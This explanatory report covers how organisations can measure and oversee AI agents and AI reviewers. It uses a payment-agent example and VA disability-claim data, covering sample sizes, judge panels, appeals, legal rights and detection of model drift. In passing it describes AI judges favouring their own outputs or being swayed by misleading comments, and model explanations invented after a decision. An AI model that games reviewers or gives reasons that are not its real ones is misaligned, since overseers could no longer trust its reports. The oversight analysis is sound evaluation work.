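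Companies often rely on an AI reviewer alone after testing it once against human verdicts and deciding that the two agree well enough. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) argues that agreement is a poor reason to do this and proposes a way to calculate how many human reviews to keep.

The calculation depends on R², the squared correlation between human verdicts and what the AI reviewer's scores predict. An R² of 0 means that the AI scores are useless for predicting human verdicts, and 1 means that they predict them perfectly. If a study with human reviews alone would need n* of them, a study with AI scores needs at least

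n = n* × (1 − R²)

human reviews for the same precision, however many cases the AI reviewer scores. In one of Kim's examples, n* is 200 and R² is 0.7, so the minimum is 60. With 400 AI scores the study needs 100 human reviews, and with 2,000 it needs 65. After that, more AI scores save almost nothing.

The payment company's AI reviewer has an R² of only 0.36, so the company would still need about 640 human reviews a month to match the precision of 1,000 without AI, or about a third fewer. The AI's high agreement rate doesn't mean it can replace most human reviews. It agrees with a perfect human reviewer on 95.65% of decisions, but a program that passed every decision without reading it would agree on 95% and have an R² of 0.

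Improving the AI reviewer saves more human work than running it on more cases. If its sensitivity were 0.90 and its specificity 0.99, R² would rise to 0.73, and 270 human reviews would be enough.

Kim also finds that people should review more cases of the kinds that the AI reviewer predicts badly. In her examples, this saves up to 12.9% of human reviews if the AI is much better on some kinds than on others, but only about 2% if the difference is moderate. Large differences do occur. She cites a study of empathic communication by Kumar and colleagues in which agreement between experts and AI ranged from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the same conversations.

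The company would have to estimate R² from a pilot sample. If the pilot makes the AI reviewer look better than it is, the company will plan too few human reviews and get a wider margin of error than it wanted. The final estimate would still be unbiased, so this failure is much milder than the fixed correction's.

Sometimes managers only need to decide between two possibilities, such as whether a new agent version has an error rate of 5% or 8%. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure called SCALE for such questions. SCALE keeps a running measure of how strongly the evidence favours one answer over the other. Each new case goes to the AI reviewer, to a person, or to the AI reviewer first and then a person if the AI verdict leaves enough doubt. The procedure stops when the evidence is strong enough, and its error guarantees account for checking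 the evidence repeatedly.

In a numerical example of their own, the researchers compared SCALE with the cheaper of two simpler methods, using only people or using only AI. SCALE cost up to 36% less when they varied the price of human review, and up to 39% less when they required more certainty. It saved the most when human review was neither very cheap nor very expensive. At those extremes, it behaved almost like one of the simpler methods.

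Ham and colleagues assume that a person's verdict is always right, and SCALE estimates the AI reviewer's error pattern from a pilot. If the agent's behaviour changes after the pilot, SCALE's guarantee presumably no longer applies. SCALE is therefore better suited to making a single decision about a fixed version of the agent than to estimating a monthly error rate.

### Panels of AI reviewers

The company may prefer to add more AI reviewers, since human reviewers are scarce and AI reviews are inexpensive. If three AI reviewers each have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.97, and they make mistakes independently, a majority vote has a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.997. About 94% of the panel's flags would be real errors, compared with 55% for one AI reviewer.

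The company would lose most of this benefit if the reviewers made the same mistakes. All three reviewers would pass about 1,350 of the month's 50,000 wrong decisions if their mistakes were unrelated, but 15,000 if they all missed the same errors.

Asking one model three times is the weakest kind of panel. Ameur and colleagues point out that a majority vote makes a reviewer more accurate on cases it usually gets right but less accurate on cases it usually gets wrong. If a model catches a certain kind of error 40% of the time, the majority of three independent attempts catches it only 35% of the time.

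Different models can also share mistakes. In the AgentRewardBench analysis that Ameur and colleagues quote, the judges' mistakes were strongly related even among runs of similar length and outcome, though two of the judges were built on the same model. If three AI reviewers made unrelated mistakes, the company could in theory estimate their accuracy from the pattern of their agreements, without any human verdicts. In a simulation, the average error of this method rose from less than 1 percentage point to 3.4 as the judges' mistakes became more alike. Having humans check a random 10% of the cases kept the average error below 1 point throughout.

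An AI reviewer may also be too lenient with work that resembles its own. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that language models can recognise their own writing and rate it more highly. Most such research concerns the quality of short texts, so the effect on payment decisions is uncertain. A company that buys its agent and its AI reviewer from the same developer has a more basic problem, because both models may have learned to misread a contract term in the same way.

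Style can sway AI reviewers too. Ham and colleagues cite a test of 26 AI judges of code, whose verdicts could change with variable names and misleading comments, and a test of 11 safety judges that reacted to apologetic or long-winded phrasing. The payment company could check for this by rewording the agent's explanations without changing the facts and counting how many verdicts change. It should also run the unchanged cases twice to see how many verdicts change anyway.

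Replacing the AI reviewer can immediately change the measured error rate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge, from a different vendor, regrade 30 of the agent-written papers from their integrity study. It passed twice as many as the official judge. Both judges ranked the agents, grouped by vendor, in the same order, which may be enough for a company that wants to know which agent is better and doesn't need exact error rates. But 30 papers are too few to show that rankings are generally stable or that the judge's vendor makes no difference.

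Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite several studies in which AI judges agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with one another. They also cite 2026 work by Song in which a reviewer built on a different model caught errors that a reviewer built on the same model missed, although the reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence.

Reviewers that work in completely different ways should share fewer mistakes than three similar models. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program, with no AI model in it, that traces each number in a paper to the experiment it came from. People agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. An AI model given the same evidence confirmed more of the genuine numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The program certified fewer than a quarter of all the numbers, and most of those it couldn't certify were fine. A payment company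 could use such a program to clear the simple cases and send the rest to an AI reviewer or a person.

A human reviewer may still catch mistakes that every automated check misses. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to run brain-imaging analyses and review the results. In one project, the hypothesis was that a difference would go in a particular direction, but the agent counted any statistically significant difference as support, even one in the opposite direction. Almost all the comparisons therefore seemed to support the hypothesis, and the automated review missed the error. A human reviewer found it by reading the code, and once it was corrected, only 12 of the 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis. Chen and colleagues then added an automatic check on direction, which should catch the same mistake in future.

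The company can estimate how much its AI reviewers' mistakes overlap from the human sample it already has. If the mistakes are unrelated, human reviewers should find only one or two errors a month among the sampled cases that all three AI reviewers passed. If they find 15, using three AI reviewers is little better than using one.

### How much oversight to hand over

The case for having AI systems oversee other AI systems starts with the volume of work. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less thorough as AI output grew.

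A legal argument also supports delegation. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that legislatures and courts have long supervised government agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their purpose. US administrative law makes this tolerable by limiting what agencies may decide and how. Congress must give an agency an understandable principle to follow, and must say so explicitly when it delegates a major question. The agency must consider the whole record and give its reasons, and a court can check that it did so even if the judges could not have made the decision themselves.

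Caputo's analysis, which he calls preliminary, is about AI governance in general, such as setting the level of risk at which a developer must test a model. But one of his examples is much like the payment company letting an AI reviewer choose which payments people look at. He thinks it may be reasonable to let an AI system decide where a developer should send its limited supply of safety testers, as long as the system explains its choices and a person approves any large shift.

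The comparison is weakest when it comes to reasons. Courts require an agency to give its true reasons, and reject plausible ones that it made up later. The research on stated reasoning suggests that a language model's explanation may also be made up after the decision, and a reviewer who reads only the explanation can't tell. Caputo hopes that monitoring a model's reasoning and examining its internal workings could eventually reveal more about why it made a decision than anyone can learn about why an agency did. Until then, the company has to judge an AI reviewer by how often it turns out to be right.

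A court is also independent of the agency it reviews. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent it reviews is more like an agency reviewing itself, so delegating review to it deserves less trust. Caputo also objects on grounds of legitimacy, since people may reasonably refuse to accept even an accurate decision if no accountable person took part in it.

Excessive caution also does harm. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, argue that strict rules for every use of AI in benefit programmes would block harmless tools and leave claimants with slow, error-prone human systems. They would match the scrutiny to the tool's autonomy, since software that checks a draft for possible errors influences the outcome much less than software that decides the claim. Software that marks claims as fraudulent with no further investigation is near the most autonomous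 end of their spectrum. Their example is an AI-driven system in Michigan that falsely accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Some of them reported fines as high as $100,000.

The payment company's AI reviewer could move from one end of that spectrum to the other without any change to its code. If a person reads each flag, it only checks for errors, as Insight does. But it raises 63,500 flags a month, and people can read at most 1,000. If the company stops reading them and automatically blocks every flagged payment, the AI reviewer is making decisions, and on the figures above nearly half of its flags are wrong. SSA still has a person at every step of its disability decisions, yet the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology and Disability Benefits' *Phase One Report* (2025) concludes that SSA's use of AI in those decisions needs additional principles and guardrails.

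A sensible division of work would have the AI reviewer read everything, sort the cases and suggest where people should look. People would write the standard, judge how much worse a wrong refusal is than a wrong payment, and decide the cases in the random sample themselves. Martin and colleagues call having people decide the sample a "human alongside the loop". The sample doesn't have to grow with the agent's output, so the company could do this at any volume. Martin and colleagues add that regular sampling keeps an agency's staff able to do the work themselves. The payment company needs such staff because all of its corrections for the AI reviewer's mistakes depend on someone who can still decide a case correctly without it.

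## Doing without appeals

If the payment company's agent wrongly refuses an invoice, the supplier may have nobody to appeal to. SSA and VA run their quality reviews alongside working appeal systems, which correct decisions and also give the agencies other benefits. A company without appeals has to get those benefits, including the corrections, some other way.

### What appeals provide besides relief

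Appeals bring in evidence that the file lacks. KSL describes a 2024 case in which VA proposed to cut a veteran's compensation for hearing loss. A review found that an automated system had missed relevant evidence in the veteran's record. The veteran also submitted more medical records, and the rating went up. A quality reviewer who reread the original file could have found the missed evidence, but not the new records.

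Appeals also give claimants, who may lose years of income to an error, a way to act on their strong incentive to look for mistakes. A reviewer earns the same salary whether or not a file contains one. After VA denied most of former Marine Randy Leger Diaz's claims, his attorney asked for a review. VA then admitted errors in collecting his medical evidence and eventually paid him for some of the conditions it had rejected.

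An outside appeal body applies its own standard, so it provides a check on the agency's own figures. Without the veterans' court, nobody could have shown that reviewers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals missed most of the defective rationales the court found. Agencies can also use appeals to decide where to look for problems. Ho and colleagues suggest searching for the issues, fact patterns and adjudicators that produce an unusual share of appeals and remands.

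### Why reversal rates mislead

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of accuracy, though Derek Debus, an attorney who represents veterans, would judge VA by how many appeals succeed or are sent back for another review. He told The War Horse that VA's internal reviews are like police officers investigating themselves, and his distrust is understandable.

According to Ho and colleagues, appeals rarely test awards, and claimants tend to appeal only the denials they expect to overturn. Others with good cases don't appeal because they lack the money or a lawyer. Circumstances unrelated to the decision also matter, such as detention, which affects whether an immigrant appeals however flawed the judge's order is. They also cite a study in which errors were about as common in cases that nobody appealed as in all cases.

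Suppose the payment company let suppliers appeal to a panel that always decides correctly. The agent refuses 200,000 requests a month, 20,000 of them wrongly, and it also makes 30,000 wrong payments. Its error rate is 5% overall and 10% among refusals. The reversal rate depends on who appeals:

| Who appeals | Wrong refusals appealed | Correct refusals appealed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
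| Mostly suppliers with strong cases | 3,000 (15%) | 1,800 (1%) | 62.5% |
| Many suppliers, because appealing is easy | 6,000 (30%) | 18,000 (10%) | 25% |
| Mostly large suppliers with lawyers and weak cases | 200 (1%) | 18,000 (10%) | 1.1% |

The agent is equally accurate in all three rows. If the company made appeals easier, the reversal rate could fall from 62.5% to 25%, and managers might conclude that the agent had improved. The appeals would not reveal any of the 30,000 wrong payments.

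AI may soon change who appeals. The War Horse interviewed a Vietnam veteran of about 80 who had ChatGPT write the narrative for a supplemental disability claim, and VA awarded him a 100% rating. If help like this becomes common, reversal rates could change a lot even if an agency's accuracy stays the same.

### VA's conflicting figures

In December 2021, VA introduced a tool called Automated Decision Support. It collects a veteran's records, scans them for keywords and data, and writes a summary. If it finds too little evidence, it orders a medical examination. A human rater then uses the summary to decide the claim. VA plans to use the tool on 90% of claims by the end of 2027.

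VA says its accuracy is improving. In a bulletin to veterans, it announced that it had cut processing times "while boosting accuracy to 94%". Margarita Devlin, a senior official, gave Congress a figure of 93.95% over 12 months in April 2026 (GovCIO Media, *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*). By June, according to The American Legion (2026), accuracy was above 94%, the highest in two years.

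An investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, published by KSL, found a very different trend in VA's data on appeals. Errors in collecting evidence rose from over 66,000 in fiscal 2021 to over 329,000 in fiscal 2026. VA tracks these errors only when a veteran appeals, so the true number could be much higher.

VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, said there was no evidence that the tool was causing errors. He attributed the increase to the growing number of higher-level reviews, in which a more senior adjudicator makes a new decision on the claim using the same file. The number of denials that veterans took to higher-level review quadrupled between 2020 and 2026.

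Slaven has a point, because reviewing more decisions uncovers more errors. Devlin told Congress that veterans consistently appeal about 11% of decisions, so appeals increase with the number of claims decided. VA completed a record 3 million claims in fiscal 2025.

But volume explains only part of the increase. CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* shows that higher-level reviews nearly doubled between fiscal 2020 and 2021, from 60,005 to 115,835. Four times the 2020 figure is about 240,000, only about twice the 2021 figure. Errors grew fivefold after 2021, so the number of errors per review rose from about 0.6 to about 1.4. This calculation is rough, because VA may have found some of the errors at other stages of appeal. The share of reviews that sent a decision back also rose, from 23% to 35%, which a larger number of reviews doesn't explain. The Beam showed Slaven this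 rise, and he did not address it.

NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* reports that pending higher-level reviews have doubled since January 2025. The number of pending reviews doesn't measure how often decisions are wrong. It can grow because more veterans ask for reviews or because reviewers work more slowly, and neither would show that decisions got worse.

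The rates suggest that VA handled the appealed cases less well, but they don't show why. VA's statistics don't separate automated errors from human ones. The War Horse article quotes a 2023 finding by VA's Office of Inspector General that the tool "identified false evidence, and missed relevant information". VA says it has since improved the tool. By April 2026 the tool was handling about 50,000 claims a month, roughly a fifth of VA's output. If veterans appealed 11% of those decisions, there would be about 66,000 appeals a year. To account for all the additional errors, the tool would have had to add four errors to each of those appealed claims, which seems like a lot.

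VA also hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, when a new law on toxic exposure made many more veterans eligible. Inexperienced staff could explain some of the errors. GovCIO Media reports that Devlin credited AI-assisted tools with raising accuracy, but that claim is no better supported, because a rise in accuracy after VA adopted the tools doesn't show that they caused it.

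VA could investigate this by comparing medical conditions, because it extended the tool to different conditions at different times. If the tool causes errors, reviewers should send back more decisions about each condition soon after the tool begins to handle it, with no such rise for conditions it doesn't yet cover.

The 94% accuracy rate and the 35% return rate can both be correct. The 94% rate is measured per medical condition, while the accuracy rate for whole claims is 84%, according to The War Horse. Suppose VA decides 100,000 claims, 16,000 of which contain an error. Veterans take 11,000 to higher-level review, and reviewers send back 35% of those, or 3,850. Even if every returned claim contained an error, more than 12,000 faulty claims would be missing from the appeal data.

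### Who could object to an agent's decision

The person who uses an agent can object to its decisions most easily. If a manager at the payment company asks the agent to pay one invoice and it pays another, she will probably notice and can correct it the same day. She is less likely to notice one overpayment among thousands of correct payments, and the overpaid supplier may not tell her.

A refused supplier didn't choose to deal with the agent, but it can object if the company tells it about the refusal, the supplier knows the reason, and somebody at the company is willing to listen.

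Other people never find out that the agent made a decision about them. Suppose the agent marks a supplier as unreliable while processing an invoice, and the purchasing department then stops inviting that supplier to bid. The drop in invitations could have many causes, so a right to appeal wouldn't help. The supplier doesn't know there is anything to appeal. Disability claimants are rarely in this position, since they applied for something and are waiting for an answer. An agent that takes many actions in each run could leave many people unaware of decisions that affect them.

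### Legal rights to an explanation or a human decision

The broadest right is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that this requires an intelligible explanation of how the system actually used the person's data, and that a mathematical formula is not enough.

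The GDPR protects only natural persons, so a supplier could use it as a sole trader but not as a limited company. Article 22 also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. VA told Congress in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. A European agency with the same arrangement could argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, even if its employees nearly always follow the software. The Court of Justice limited that argument in December 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

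An organisation can measure whether a person is really making the decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) suggests checking how often officials overrule the software and whether they approve its recommendations faster than they could have read the files.

The UK loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most solely automated decisions but keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. The EU's AI Act of 2024 will provide a right to an explanation of the part AI played in a decision, even if the decision isn't solely automated, once its rules for high-risk systems take effect. This right covers only listed uses, such as public benefits and credit scoring, and probably not the payment of invoices.

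The US has no general equivalent. A federal rule, Regulation B, requires a lender that refuses someone consumer credit to give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, normally within 30 days. The rule applies whether or not software made the decision, but it gives no right to human review. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to provide timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, to people affected by "high-impact" AI. According to Caputo, 445 of the 3,611 AI uses that agencies reported in their 2025 inventory were high-impact. The budget office's instruction is directed at agencies, so a claimant probably couldn't enforce it in court.

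The Constitution may help when a public body makes the decision. Houston's school district used a private company's secret software to rate teachers and refused to renew some contracts because of low scores. In 2017 a federal court let the teachers pursue a due process claim, mainly because they had no way to check or challenge their scores. The parties later settled. A private payment company has no constitutional duty to give its suppliers due process.

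### Substitutes for an appeal

The payment company can offer more than the law requires. It could start by telling each refused supplier that an AI agent made the decision, which contract term and figures it relied on, and how to reach a person. These notices cost little, but someone has to check them, because the agent will probably write them too.

VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) reviewed automated decisions on death benefits for veterans' survivors from September 2023 to August 2024. It found at least 8,000 decisions or letters that left out findings in the survivor's favour and had faults such as incomplete summaries of the evidence. GAO told Congress that the review found legal or procedural problems in almost all of the automated decisions and letters. A survivor whose letter leaves out favourable findings can't tell which parts of their case VA has already accepted.

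A complaint channel has the same bias as an appeal, but the company can measure that bias. Each monthly random sample should contain about 20 wrong refusals. The company can give those suppliers time to complain before telling them about the error, and count how many do. If 36 of the 240 found in a year complain, then about 15% of all wrongly refused suppliers do, and each justified complaint represents about seven wrong refusals. The company should also compare complaint rates for small and large suppliers, since small ones may be less likely to complain.

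Random review also finds errors that nobody has complained about. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) sampled cases closed in 2024 in which VA had proposed or decided to reduce a veteran's payments, whether or not anyone had objected. It estimated that claims processors made at least one error in about 9,300 of 27,100 cases, or 34%. This figure isn't comparable with VA's 94% accuracy rate, because reductions are a special kind of case and some of the errors may not have changed the amount paid.

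The death-benefit review likewise found legal errors in at least 2% of decisions, with an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments. It checked whether the software had granted benefits correctly, which appeals seldom test.

Reviewers who only reread a file won't find evidence that was never in it. They can get some of it by contacting the supplier in each of the roughly 200 refusals in the monthly sample and asking what the agent missed. They could also ask whether the supplier understood the notice.

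An advocate could replace the opponent who wants to find a mistake. The company would have a person or a second AI model look for evidence against a refusal and present a human reviewer with the strongest honest case for the supplier. An AI advocate could do this for every refusal. Caputo makes a similar argument for AI oversight in general, because the alternative is often no review at all.

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether AI advocates improve such decisions. One danger is that the advocate will argue well for everybody, even though nine out of ten refusals are correct. The company could test the advocate on 400 refusals that people have already rechecked carefully, finding 40 of them wrong. New reviewers would see half the cases with the advocate's argument and half without it. The advocate is useful if its arguments lead them to reverse more of the wrong refusals and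 few of the correct ones.

None of this helps the supplier marked as unreliable unless somebody knows the mark exists. The company should therefore list the kinds of action that can affect people outside the transaction, find those actions in the agent's logs and sample them separately. If a mark is wrong, the company should remove it and tell the supplier, who would otherwise never know why the invitations had stopped.

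### Should courts defer to a good audit?

These substitutes work only if an organisation wants to find its own errors. Caputo proposes that US courts give government agencies a reason to look for their errors, through a standard of review he calls "deference to audit".

Caputo would have courts ask whether the agency had tested its AI system properly, rather than ask the agency to explain its decision, because the system's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The agency would keep a file on each system that records its purpose, data, measured accuracy for different groups, stress tests, monitoring and who is responsible for it. Independent auditors would check that the agency had met set standards. Caputo suggests combining internal audit units with outside bodies, such as GAO and the inspectors general, and a central office for the systems that matter most.

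If the agency had done all this, the court would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable. If not, the court would be more sceptical. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as bias that the audit had missed, but not merely by asserting that AI is untrustworthy.

Caputo expects one audit to serve many decisions, so that the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the work it covers. He accepts that his proposal fails if audit costs instead rise in step with the complexity of the models.

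VA's figures suggest that much would depend on what the auditors measured. An agency that showed a court only its 94% accuracy rate would look reliable. The court would learn more if the audit standard also required the accuracy rate for whole claims, separate rates for awards and denials, and the share of appealed decisions that reviewers sent back.

A more basic objection is that high average accuracy does not remedy an individual wrongful refusal. A supplier with a valid $900 invoice has a contractual right to that money, however many other suppliers' invoices the agent decides correctly. The same people may also be wrongly refused repeatedly. Where there are many human examiners, someone with an unusual case may get a more careful one next time, but an agent that misreads one supplier's invoices may refuse that supplier every month while its overall accuracy stays at 95%.

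But appeals also fail most of the people who are wrongly refused. In the first row of the earlier table, appeals correct only 3,000 of the 20,000 wrong refusals. If audits led the company to halve its wrong refusals, 10,000 more invoices would be paid each month, including many from suppliers who would never have appealed. Appeals help only people who know how to use them, so they are not obviously fairer to individuals.

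This is a good argument for audits, but not for refusing to hear someone who has found a mistake in their own case. In Caputo's example, a challenge succeeds by showing a flaw in the system, but a supplier whose invoice the agent misread once shouldn't have to prove that the system is flawed. A good audit could reasonably settle whether an organisation may use an agent, but it can't show that a particular refusal was correct.

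Hearing individual cases takes reviewers' time but corrects errors efficiently. If the payment company used 400 of its 1,000 monthly reviews for appeals like those in the first row, it would correct about 250 wrong refusals, compared with about 20 from 1,000 random reviews. The remaining 600 reviews could stay random and still measure the agent's error rate. But 4,800 suppliers would appeal each month, and 4,400 of them would have to wait until the company hired more reviewers or fixed the faults behind the refusals.

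## Measuring an agent that changes

An accuracy rate describes past decisions. When SSA uses a quarterly rate to manage a state agency, it assumes that the next quarter will resemble the last. That assumption usually holds because the agency has many examiners and rarely replaces more than a few at a time. The payment company can't make the same assumption, because the model behind all of its agent's decisions can change overnight.

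### Where changes come from

Suppose the company's measured error rate rises from 5% to 7%, and the rise is too large to be chance. Several changes could have caused it.

| What changed | What the company would see | What it can log |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A sudden shift, often in several types of request | The version name, if the developer's names are reliable |
| Instructions, tools or settings | A sudden shift, mostly in requests that use the changed part | Every edit, its date and who approved it |
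| The agent's stored memory | A gradual shift, which may differ between copies of the agent | A copy of the memory at each decision |
| Mix of requests | A new overall rate, but the same rate within each type | The type, supplier and amount of every request |
| Contracts or rules | New errors on requests the agent used to get right | The date each rule took effect |
| Human reviewers | Different verdicts on the same files | Who graded each file, and with which guide |
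| AI reviewer | A new flag rate without a matching change in human verdicts | Its version and instructions |

A change in the mix of requests can cause the whole rise even if the agent stays the same, in which case replacing the model would not help. In the earlier example, the agent got 3% of routine requests and 23% of disputed invoices wrong, and a tenth of all requests were disputed. If that share doubles to a fifth, the overall error rate becomes 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 23%, or 7%.

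*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, a change in the incoming cases, from concept drift, a change in what counts as the right answer. People have trouble with concept drift too. Ho and colleagues warn that experienced adjudicators develop mental shortcuts that may no longer comply with current policy. An agent that remembers how it handled last year's contracts could make the same mistake.

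The company controls most of what it needs to log. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends pinning the model (requesting one exact version) and recording its name with every decision. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends also logging the version of any document index the agent searches and the approval for each change to its instructions or settings.

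The model itself is harder to track because the developer runs it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that sell access to their models. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in its published safety evaluation. Such verification is technically possible for at least some systems. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the deployed files, so customers can check that the files have not changed.

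### Changes measured in 2025 and 2026

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*) looked for unannounced changes by sending the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months. Each time, they requested a single token (a word or piece of a word) and the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they compared averages over 24 queries. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, or about one per service every 14 months.

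Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. The researchers found none on OpenAI's 19 services. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and no provider confirmed a change. Two hosting companies replied but declined to give details. Still, the check would cost the payment company about 14 cents a year at the prices the researchers used. It only requires a provider that reveals the probabilities, as 23% of the services the researchers could reach through one large gateway did.

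An experiment's result may have changed because the AI evaluator it used had changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a test of how an AI evaluator influences agents that adapt to its feedback. In May 2026, with a dated version of GPT-4o as the evaluator, the researchers found a strong effect in all eight runs. In June, they repeated the test with the same version name and found an effect of exactly zero in all eight runs. They concluded that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. That is possible, but a fault in their own software could also have produced the zeros.

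Faults in the system that runs a model can also make its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how a routing error sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. The error affected about 0.8% of requests at first, then rose to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some users were affected much more than the average. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

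In the spring of 2026, three changes overlapped in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, none of them was a new model:

- On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. It reversed this on April 7 after users complained.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The agent carried on working but increasingly forgot why it had made its choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
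- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from the usual variation in user feedback. A payment company that saw only a monthly error rate would have found it even harder to separate the causes.

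Planned replacements are frequent too. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on April 16. A company that upgraded each time would have had at most two and a half months to measure the older model, enough time for about 2,500 human reviews. It could keep the old version longer, but not indefinitely. Abraham and Bucknall note that the developer Cohere withdrew a model version labelled March 2024 from its own service in September 2025, about 18 months later.

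### Why monthly samples miss a large rise

If the agent's error rate really does rise from 5% to 7%, it makes 20,000 more wrong decisions a month. Reviewers who check 1,000 decisions before the change and 1,000 after it should find about 50 errors and then about 70. But chance affects both samples, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000) = 0.0106

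To be significant at the usual 95% level, the measured difference has to be at least 1.96 times its standard error, or about 2.1 percentage points. The true difference is 2 points, so the company would detect the rise about 47% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the company would need about 2,200 reviews before the change and another 2,200 after it, each taking more than two months to complete as a set.

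A longer record of the old agent makes the rise easier to detect. If the company had 12,000 reviews from the previous year, it would detect the rise about 76% of the time after one new month of 1,000 reviews. But this requires the old agent to have stayed the same for that whole year, and it may not have.

Software can detect a change much sooner by monitoring all one million decisions. With the AI reviewer described earlier, which catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 3% of correct decisions, the flag rate would rise from 6.35% to about 7.7%. That increase is around ten times the standard error for a single day's 33,000 decisions. The share of requests refused and the average number of steps per run are just as easy to track. Because all these figures also vary with the day of the week and the season, the company should set its alarm thresholds based on their normal variation, rather than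 on the standard error alone.

However, the flag rate would rise just as much if the AI reviewer began wrongly flagging 4.4% of correct decisions instead of 3%. When the rate rises, the company should therefore do some of its human reviews early to find out whether the flagged errors are real.

### Control charts and running totals

Managers who check the error rate every month need a rule for when to worry, or they will react to chance variation. Factories have long used control charts for this. The company calculates the expected number of errors from a period when the agent was stable, here 50 in 1,000 reviews. The standard error is 6.9 errors, so the company sets a limit three standard errors above the expected number, at about 70.7. Any month with 71 or more errors triggers an alarm.

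If the agent's error rate stays at 5%, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 35 years. But if the rate rises to 7%, the chance of an alarm in any one month is again about 47%. A limit at two standard errors, or 64 errors, would raise that chance to 79%, but would also give a false alarm about every three years. Since investigating a false alarm costs much less than 20,000 wrong decisions a month, the lower limit seems better for this company.

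A control chart judges each month separately, so it wastes the evidence from several slightly bad months in a row. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. It goes back to work by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, which *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to monitoring language models. The company picks a reference number halfway between the good and the bad rate, here 60 errors. Each month it adds the number of errors above 60 to the total, or subtracts the number below 60, and never lets the total fall below zero:

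new total = max(0, old total + errors this month − 60)

Suppose it sets the alarm to go off when the total passes 10.

| Month | Errors in 1,000 reviews | Alarm on the chart (71 or more)? | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 52 | No | 0 |
| May | 64 | No | 4 |
| June | 66 | No | 10 |
| July | 63 | No | 13 (alarm) |

No single month reaches the chart's limit, but the running total passes 10 in July. The running total also catches everything the chart does, since one month with 71 errors adds 11 to it. False alarms are only slightly more frequent, at about one every 27 years.

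CUSUM is most useful for small, lasting rises. If the error rate goes from 5% to 6%, the chart with the limit at 71 takes about a year on average to detect the rise, while CUSUM takes about six and a half months. For a rise to 7%, the averages are much closer, at 2.1 months for the chart and 1.8 for CUSUM. Neither is fast, because a sample of 1,000 reviews a month limits how quickly either method can detect rises this small.

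Both methods also need a trustworthy baseline. In a simulation in *Recursive Governance* (2026), three healthy agents set off mild warnings under one way of calculating normal variation but passed under another. The same monitor caught all seven agents that the researchers had made drift, but the drift was large.

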